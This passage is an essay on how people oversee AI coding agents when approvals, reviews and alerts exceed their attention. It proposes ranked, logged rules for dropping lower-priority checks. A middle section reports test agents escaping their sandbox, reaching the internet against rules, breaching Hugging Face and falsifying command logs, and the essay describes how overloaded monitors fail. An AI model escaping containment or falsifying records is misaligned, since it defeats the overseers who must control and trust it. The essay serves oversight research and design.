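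Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

### Reviewing finished work as output doubles

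If people stop checking individual actions, they depend more on reviewing the result. Software companies have long reviewed results through pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally examines before anyone merges them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one software company before and after June 2025, when its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

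After ten months, the company was close to its target, and about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-authored work. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
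| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| With an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers as a group commented on more pull requests than before, but the total grew faster, so the percentage with a comment fell. For every 100 pull requests the company once handled, it now had 310. On these figures, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without a comment.

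Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the records don't show how many had stopped checking. They may also have spent their time on the changes that needed it most. He et al. found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These results are evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But developers may not discover a security hole or badly organized code for months, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss such problems. Their study covered one company with unusually generous AI budgets and did not assign the tools at random. Late in the study, the company also began approving some pull requests automatically, so managers' decisions account for part of the decline in human review.

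More time for each review would not solve the whole problem, because people can check diligently and still miss the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw a coding agent whose work contained silent defects, which produce no error message. They ran tests and looked at the output, but often didn't run the test that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, though their success at finding defects varied a good deal. A supervisor could not have told good work from bad by asking them whether they had checked it.

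### Watching several agents at once

Many developers now run several agents in parallel, which resembles working combined positions in a control tower. Suppose a developer supervises four agents that each request 30 approvals an hour. If reading and judging each command takes 20 seconds, the approvals take 40 minutes of every hour. With six agents, they take the whole hour. The developer can cut this to a few minutes by approving commands without reading them, and an observer could not easily tell.

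Researchers have only begun to study this arrangement. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), they interviewed or observed 14 developers who regularly ran agents in parallel, and found that the developers struggled to coordinate the sessions and keep track of them. The difficulties included switching between tasks, monitoring, and working out where a session stood after an interruption. The researchers then built a tool to help and had 16 developers do matched coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, developers completed more tasks and finished the whole set more often. These results measure output, not whether the developers caught more of the agents' mistakes.

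The size of the task also affects which checks people keep. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examined how 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at the same technology company, supervised software agents. The developers gave the agents fairly small tasks, so they could skip live monitoring and review the result without much trouble. Skipping live monitoring is a reasonable way to save attention when mistakes are easy to find and reverse, but it is less safe when an agent works for hours. The longest sessions in Anthropic's Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes of unbroken work to over 45 in three months.

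*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can examine. Reviewers begin to trust the output, approve it by reflex and eventually lose the knowledge they need to judge it. According to the paper, this can continue for a long time before a failure gets through. During that time, a manager who counts approvals would still see a full record of checks.

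### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A technical report OpenAI published in August lists several earlier occasions when its staff saw signs of trouble.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
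|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI's account mentions no response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found signs of a takeover in a software service the agents used | They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
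| 19 July | The security tool raised another alert | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

People investigated the 27 June warning and correctly identified the agents as the source, but judged that the test could continue. After the outage, they repaired the weakness they had found, and the agents found another. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time that agents were using a message board, or why it mattered, although responders had linked the board to the June alert.

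At OpenAI, people in different teams each had part of the information. The FAA addresses a similar gap by requiring a controller who notices danger to another controller's aircraft to tell that controller. The report doesn't give the number of other alerts OpenAI's on-call staff were handling, so we can't tell whether workload affected their decision.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the June decision, but relied on OpenAI's own report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI safety. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's own investigation and the effectiveness of its safeguards from their review, so they neither confirm nor dispute OpenAI's account of the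 warnings.

Wijk and colleagues' work also shows how much attention an audit takes. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 agent transcripts, most of them very long. They had AI agents do most of the reading and write more than a thousand pages of analysis, then checked what they could by hand. Some of the reading agents' errors went unnoticed for some time, and the team expects that others remain. The reading agents also ran on one of the two models involved in the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had falsified the record of some commands, mostly in small and obvious experiments. Auditors who sample logs therefore can't assume that every log is accurate.

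OpenAI's most severe alerts now page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects the teams on call to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the warning is false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that the warning was false. Paragraph 2-1-6 requires controllers to act once they believe aircraft are unsafely close. OpenAI's rule sets a lower threshold, since staff must act even when they are unsure. This is feasible because a test, unlike an aircraft in flight, can be paused.

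The time limit could also create pressure to dismiss alerts quickly. If most alerts are false but take an hour to disprove, staff will either pause work constantly or start accepting weak evidence that nothing is wrong. OpenAI's plan gives no false alarm rate for its new monitors. The company says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is its own estimate, made with hindsight, and someone would still have had to act on the page.

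### What the developers' rules leave out

Anthropic's rules for auto mode specify which actions may go without a check. They sort actions by how much damage each could do and whether the user could reverse it. Reading a file needs no approval, while the classifier should never approve sending secrets outside the company. Anthropic designed the system because people tire of approving prompts, but the sorting doesn't change with how busy the user is. Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It doesn't say whether a user short of time should give up that review or the approval of plans.

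OpenAI's plan ranks alerts by severity and is meant to define the response each level requires. It specifies which alerts wake people up, but not which of two simultaneous severe alerts on-call staff should handle first, or which routine reviews they may postpone meanwhile. OpenAI is also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers a page, which would keep that check working when the responder is overloaded or absent.

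*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) criticizes guidance from two other companies, Salesforce and Amazon's cloud business AWS, for describing what people should do without considering how they behave after hours of prompts. None of the rules described here ranks kinds of checks by priority or states what a person may omit under heavy load. These rules come from company documents, mostly from two AI developers, and a regulator or a business that uses agents may have written such a ranking.

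He and his colleagues recommend something close to one for code review. They advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, to set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and to keep track of code that nobody reads any more.

Some users have made their own ranking of which agent work to check most closely. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai, who usually runs three or four sessions at once and looks in when he needs to. When Claude reviews another person's pull request for him, he goes back to approving by hand and reads each review himself, because that work affects other teams.

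## Should rules for AI agents say which checks may be dropped first?

A habit like Kai's helps only the person who has it. A colleague who took over his sessions wouldn't know which ones to watch closely, and people who used the agents' work couldn't tell what he had skipped. A written rule could solve both problems for everyone in a company who supervises agents. The six-part rule proposed here is based on the controllers' rules. Some of it already appears in published guidance for agents, which is cited where it applies.

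### What the rule would contain

The rule would begin with a list of protected checks, which a supervisor may not drop however busy they are. The FAA's order gives separation and safety alerts this protection. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contains much of what such a list needs. It advises organizations to have a person approve high-stakes actions, such as edits to sensitive data; irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions; and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside the scope of its work.

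A protected check is worth little if the agent can act without it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, where the agent can still act after someone records a rejection, from a gate that stops the agent. The company that wanted old customer accounts removed would need a gate before any deletion from its live database.

The company must also decide what happens when nobody carries out a protected check in time. IMDA suggests denying the action by default when supervisors are unreachable. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) describes a design in which a separate program judges the safety of an AI system's proposals. If that program takes too long, the design blocks high-risk actions but may let lower-risk ones proceed, as long as it logs them and refers them for later review. AWS warns that agents can stall indefinitely if the reviewer is away and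 the approval process has no time limit or fallback. To avoid this, a company could keep the action blocked but send the request to a second person after ten minutes.

After the protected checks, the rule would list the remaining checks in the order they may be dropped. The FAA doesn't go this far, because it thinks situations vary too much for a standard list. A company could set a default order and let the supervisor depart from it if they state a reason. The order should depend on how much harm each check prevents, because the checks that draw the most attention are often not the most important. For example, an agent that needs permission to run a trivial command is held up until someone answers, but a finished change can go unread without any visible delay.

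The supervisor also needs to know when they may start dropping checks. The FAA relies on each controller's own judgment of workload, but the Washington controller felt overwhelmed, thought about asking for help and didn't. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, proposes a measurable trigger. An organization would set a maximum review load for each reviewer and level of risk. It would then track measures such as how long approvals have waited, how many each person handles in an hour and how long they spend on each. If the load exceeds the limit, the organization must slow the agents, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. These remedies all keep the checks, so a rule that allows some to be dropped would go beyond the proposal, though it could use the same measurements.

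*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suggests another measure, the share of agents' actions that go to a person for approval. A low share may mean that important actions proceed without review, and a high share may exhaust the reviewers. But the share is a weak trigger for dropping checks because it doesn't measure workload. Reviewers can easily handle 10% of 50 actions, but not 10% of 5,000.

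Queue length can also mislead, because a supervisor who approves everything without reading it will always have an empty queue and never reach the trigger. IMDA suggests tracking how often supervisors reject or change agents' actions and how quickly they respond, since very few rejections or very fast answers may mean that supervisors have stopped reading.

Each skipped check would be recorded. Controllers don't have to record what they omit, but a program that routes agents' work to a supervisor can easily log the check, the agent, the time and the length of the queue. AWS already recommends structured logs of oversight decisions, and skipping a check is one such decision.

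The supervisor's colleagues would receive notice when a check is dropped. British controllers must tell pilots when they reduce a service, even though the calls take up time on a busy frequency. For agents, the notice could be a label on the work, such as "nobody reviewed this plan". The program would add it without taking any of the supervisor's time. A colleague about to merge the agent's code could then review the plan or wait until someone else has.

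The last part would cover how dropped checks are restored. Under the FAA's rules, a controller resumes the duty when workload permits, without announcing it. For agents, the program could restore the dropped checks once the queue had stayed short for half an hour, and remove the label from new work. It could also bring back the items that the supervisor had skipped. A controller can't usefully do this, because a traffic advisory loses its value within minutes, but someone can review a program's code the next morning. There may be less to examine by then, because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out, the details of an agent's work lie across many components that can change or disappear. The program should therefore save the plan and logs of any unchecked work.

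The rule should also limit how long checks may lapse. The Washington tower had kept its two positions combined for five hours before the collision. If a trigger stays on for more than two hours, for example, the decision could pass to a manager with the power to slow the agents or add staff.

### Two precedents in computing

Large computer services have long had rules for discarding work. When a phone shows search results, many programs in a data centre send each other requests, and a sudden rush of them can overload the machines. Google's *Handling Overload* describes a system in which every request carries one of four labels.

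| Label | Google's description |
|---|---|
| CRITICAL_PLUS | Users will see serious effects if the request fails |
| CRITICAL | Users will see effects, though perhaps less serious ones; the default for live services |
| SHEDDABLE_PLUS | Some failures are expected; the default for batch jobs, which can try again minutes or hours later |
| SHEDDABLE | Frequent partial failures and occasional complete ones are expected |

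Each server measures how much of its capacity is in use, usually as processor time. As usage approaches set thresholds, the server rejects requests with the lower labels first. When a customer has used up its quota, the server rejects requests with a given label only if it is already rejecting all those with lower labels. Further requests carry the label of the request that triggered them, so a request that reaches a database three steps away still has the label of the search page or batch job that started it.

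Several of Google's practices would carry over to oversight checks. Google used to measure capacity in requests per second, but found this a poor guide because one request can use far more computing resources than another. A company should likewise measure its capacity for oversight in minutes of reviewers' attention instead of number of approvals. Google also separates importance from urgency. The suggestions that appear while someone types a search are useless unless they arrive at once, but Google is willing to drop them. An agent's request for permission can likewise be urgent but unimportant. If an agent gives part of a task to another agent, checks on the second agent's actions should be as protected from being dropped as checks on the original task.

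Google expects its services to have enough capacity to handle all the traffic they expect with the top two labels. The labels determine what fails in an unusual rush and are not a substitute for capacity. A company that follows this practice would first make sure its supervisors can complete every protected check on a normal day.

The comparison fails in one important way. When Google rejects a program's request, the program receives an error message and can try again or do without the answer. An agent receives no such message when a person skips a check, so it carries on as if the check had found nothing wrong. The record and the notice in the rule for agents are meant to replace the missing error message.

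Google also found that a server can spend most of its capacity rejecting requests. Programs therefore hold back some of their requests when, over the past two minutes, they have sent about twice as many as the server has accepted. Agents could similarly work more slowly when their requests for approval pile up. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, the book that contains the chapter, has since been completely rewritten, so the company's current practice may differ.

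The other precedent comes from aircraft computers, which often run important and unimportant tasks on one processor. A certification standard for aviation software assigns each task a level from A, where a fault might cause the loss of the aircraft, to D, where a fault could at worst cause inconvenience. Engineers must show that each task will finish by its deadline, but they can only estimate the longest time it could take. The more certain they need to be, the longer the estimate.

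*Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (Vestal, 2007) proposed giving each task several estimates of its longest running time, some more cautious than others. When engineers check whether a task at level A, the most important level, will meet its deadline, they use the most cautious estimates for every task that could delay it. When they check a less important task, they use less cautious estimates.

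| Task | Runs every | Longest time, ordinary estimate | Longest time, cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level B | 2 units of time | 1 | 2 |
| Level A | 4 units of time | 1 | 1 |

A common method runs the task with the shortest deadline first, which here is the level B task. By the cautious estimate, that task could take all the available time and leave none for the level A task. If the level A task runs first, it always finishes after one unit. The level B task then finishes after two units by the ordinary estimate, just meeting its deadline. If the level B task takes longer than expected, it misses its deadline without affecting the more important level A task.

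Vestal tested his methods on workloads from three avionics systems and found that the processors could carry 11%, 42% and 59% more work than a traditional analysis allowed. He called the results suggestive rather than conclusive because he had to construct some of the estimates himself.

Vestal's 2007 method changes the order of tasks and how engineers check deadlines, but it doesn't suspend any task. Later researchers added suspension. *Uniprocessor Mixed Criticality Scheduling* (Guo et al., 2018) describes systems in which less important tasks use spare capacity, and the processor may drop them when an important task runs longer than usual. Some versions guarantee the less important tasks a reduced service instead of none.

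A company overseeing AI agents should use cautious time estimates when planning its protected checks. If an approval usually takes two minutes but can take three, the company should allow three minutes for each approval it has promised never to drop. It can use the usual time for checks it may drop.

*Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, by Graydon and Bate, found that researchers in this field use the word "criticality" with several related but different meanings. A rule for agents could have the same problem if one manager called a check critical because a fault would do great harm, and another called it critical because the agent was waiting for an answer.

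Unlike a human supervisor, a processor also stops a task on command and works as fast in its eighth hour as in its first. Estimates of how long a check takes are therefore less reliable for a person than for a processor.

### Ranking checks by harm averted per minute

To put the droppable checks in order, a company could estimate how much harm each one averts for every minute it takes:

harm averted per minute = chance of a fault × chance of catching it × harm if nobody catches it ÷ minutes

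Suppose one person supervises a company's agents and can give them 60 minutes of attention an hour. All figures in this example are invented.

| Check | Number an hour | Minutes each | Minutes an hour | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of irreversible actions | 18 | 2 | 36 | Protected |
| Response to monitor alerts | 4 | 5 | 20 | Protected |
| Review of plans | 6 | 4 | 24 | Droppable |
| Samples of finished work | 5 | 4 | 20 | Droppable |
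| **Total** | | | **100** | |

The protected checks take 56 minutes of each hour. That leaves four minutes for the droppable checks, which would take 44, so the supervisor can do only one of them.

| Droppable check | Chance of a fault | Chance of catching it | Harm if nobody catches it | Harm averted by one check | Harm averted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review | 5% | 60% | $2,000 | $60 | $15 |
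| Sample of finished work | 10% | 50% | $400 | $20 | $5 |

On these estimates, the supervisor should spend the four minutes on a plan review. Five plan reviews and five samples are still missed each hour, which together would have averted $400 of harm ($300 from the plan reviews and $100 from the samples).

The company could slow the agents instead. If the number of checks falls in proportion to the agents' output, running them at 60% of full speed cuts the checking time needed from 100 minutes to 60, and the supervisor can do every check. At 75%, the supervisor has time for the protected checks and all the plan reviews, and skips only the samples.

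| Choice | Agents' output | Checks that lapse | Averted harm lost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop checks | 100% | Five of six plan reviews, all samples | $400 |
| Slow a little and drop samples | 75% | All samples | $75 |
| Slow until everything fits | 60% | None | $0 |

The best speed depends on the value of the agents' work, minus the harm from faults that no check would catch. If an hour's work at full speed is worth less than $500, the company should slow the agents to 60%, because the extra 15% of output at 75% is worth less than the $75 of harm. If it is worth between $500 and $1,300, 75% is best. Above $1,300, the company gains by running at full speed and letting most of the droppable checks lapse, if it bears the harm itself. If the harm falls on customers, a company that counts only its own costs will run the agents too fast.

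All three choices fill every minute of the hour, which nobody can sustain. If each approval took 15 seconds longer than expected, the protected checks alone would take 60.5 minutes at full speed. Alerts also arrive in bunches, as aircraft do.

A tired supervisor may do even the protected checks badly. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. The simulation used 125 agent actions that Turan chose to be hard to judge. When reliability began to fall after 50 reviews, 39% of dangerous actions got through if the system sent every action to the reviewer, compared with 22% if it sent 72% of actions.

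Turan acknowledges that this follows from how he set up the reviewer, and he did not measure real people. But it is reasonable to assume that people tire. If they tire as he assumes, the invented supervisor, who does 23 checks an hour at full speed, would pass 50 checks in the third hour and fall to 20% reliability by the end of the fourth. Dropping less important checks can therefore make the protected ones more reliable, as well as freeing time.

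The company could also have its agents interrupt people less. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gave customer-service agents a budget for interrupting the user. In tests with simulated users, these agents took up less attention and got better overall results than agents that could ask without limit. But these agents needed to learn details and preferences from the users. A budget that suits such questions could be dangerous if it also covered requests for permission to delete records, so protected approvals should not count against it.

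### When the protected checks no longer fit

If the company doubled its agents and kept one supervisor, the checks would take 200 minutes of work each hour. The protected checks alone would take 112, so the supervisor would be 52 minutes short even after dropping all the others.

The company can slow all the agents to about 54% of full speed, so that the protected checks fit into the supervisor's 60 minutes. It would then have no plan reviews or samples, and would get only 7% more work than from the original agents at full speed. A second supervisor would raise the available attention to 120 minutes, which is enough for the protected checks and two of the 22 droppable ones.

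The company could also make some actions reversible. If its database kept deleted records for 30 days, a wrong deletion would take an hour to repair instead of destroying the customers' data, and approvals of deletions could move to the list of droppable checks. If deletions made up half of the approvals, the protected checks for the doubled agents would take 76 minutes instead of 112. They still wouldn't fit into the hour, but the company would need to slow the agents much less.

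*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output in fields where mistakes do severe harm, describes the problem more generally. It calculates the review workload as the number of submissions times the work each one needs, and argues that if the number keeps growing, a system that relies only on supervision can last only for a limited time. Suppose the agents' work in the invented company grew by 10% a month from its original level. One supervisor could no longer complete the protected checks after the first month, and two would manage for about eight months. Software that halved the time for each check would help for as long as a second supervisor, and then the company would be short of time again.

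The paper limits its argument to cases where anyone can submit work, so the reviewers don't control the volume. That describes a scientific journal flooded with AI-written articles, but usually not a company that runs its own agents, since the company decided how many to start.

### Would a written list help or harm?

People already skip checks without a rule. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* skimmed the agents' output, treated test results as a proxy for correct code and used the plan to follow what the agent was doing. The paper treats these habits as necessary adaptations, not laziness. A rule would let other people see and question the omissions. In the invented case, the log would show ten omitted checks an hour, and after a week a manager could learn that five out of six plans had gone unread. The FAA made some traffic advisories mandatory only after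 collisions in which controllers had omitted them. A company with a log could move a check to the protected list before anyone was harmed.

But the log would show only the checks that people skipped, not the ones they did badly. A supervisor who approved 18 irreversible actions in two minutes would have a perfect record. Even diligent reviewers can miss faults, as the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes mixing known errors into the approvals and counting how many the reviewers catch under a normal load. The company could use this test to find out whether its protected checks work, though it would take some of the supervisor's time.

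Supervisors may also stop doing the checks on the list altogether. One who used to fit in a third plan review might stop after the first because the rule allows it. Managers might loosen the list, as managers at the Washington tower loosened the instruction to keep the helicopter position separate. These risks are especially high at the invented company, which is 40 minutes short in every hour, so the condition for dropping checks would always be met.

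The time limit and the record partly answer this objection, since a permanent overload would have to go to a manager and would appear in the log. They don't help if the manager is content with the overload. But a company without a list can neglect its checks just as easily, as the users who switched off Claude Code's permission prompts did, and it will have less evidence of what went wrong.

Rare dangers are a more serious problem for the ranking. Suppose that one piece of finished work in 1,000 contains signs that an agent is misusing a password, that sampling that piece has a 50% chance of revealing the misuse, and that the harm would be $500,000. This danger adds $62.50 a minute to the value of sampling, raising it to $67.50, well above the $15 for plan reviews. If the signs appear in only one piece in 10,000, the value of sampling rises to just $11.25, and plan reviews still rank higher.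 The supervisor would struggle to tell which rate is correct. Even at the higher rate, there is a 61% chance of catching nothing in 1,000 samples, which take 25 eight-hour days if none are dropped.

A reasonable response is to keep doing every check at least occasionally. The supervisor in the invented case has one four-minute slot an hour for droppable checks. Giving every fourth slot to a sample instead of a plan review would cost an average of $10 an hour on the original estimates, a low price for some chance of finding a danger those estimates omit. Because people who know which checks lapse could exploit the gap, the company should choose the remaining checks at random and keep its exact thresholds confidential.

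The other estimates are uncertain too. If a fault in finished work did more than $1,200 of harm instead of $400, sampling would rank above plan reviews even without any rare danger. People may also disagree about which actions are risky. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. Overall agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Real reviewers may agree more or less than these simulated ones.

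Without a written ranking, a supervisor also has to guess under pressure which check matters more, with nobody else there to correct the guess. Written estimates can be improved with the results of the company's own checks. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) tested a similar idea for allocating a limited number of human answers across tasks when an AI system predicts the rest. A method that learned which tasks needed the most human correction matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer human answers in artificial data, but only up to 4.5% fewer in a real survey. The study measured errors in statistical estimates, not harm from agents, but the small gain on real data is a reason not to expect much from fine distinctions in the ranking. A rough order with two or three levels would be easier to defend than a ranking based on exact dollar estimates.

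The hardest objection to answer is that agents, unlike aircraft in flight, can usually be paused. A company whose supervisor falls behind can stop starting new tasks, and many agents already stop often for a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 working systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. If the company can slow its agents and keep every check, a rule on dropping checks may mainly give it an excuse to drop some instead.

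Pausing can cause problems beyond lost output, however. An agent that stops halfway through moving customers' records may leave some in the old database, some in the new one and some in both. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), on robots and other agents that act in the physical world, describes a system that halts all actions if its supervising software fails, and warns that halting may cause failures in time-critical work. An agent that is blocking an attack on a company's network has the same problem, since the attack continues while the supervisor catches up.

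A company could settle this before each task by recording whether the agent can stop safely and at which points. When the supervisor is overloaded, agents that can stop would pause at their next safe point, and the supervisor would skip droppable checks only for those that can't. In the invented case, if a quarter of the checks belonged to agents that must keep running, those agents would need 25 minutes of attention an hour. The supervisor could do all of their checks and spend the other 35 minutes checking the remaining agents, which could then run at a little under half speed.
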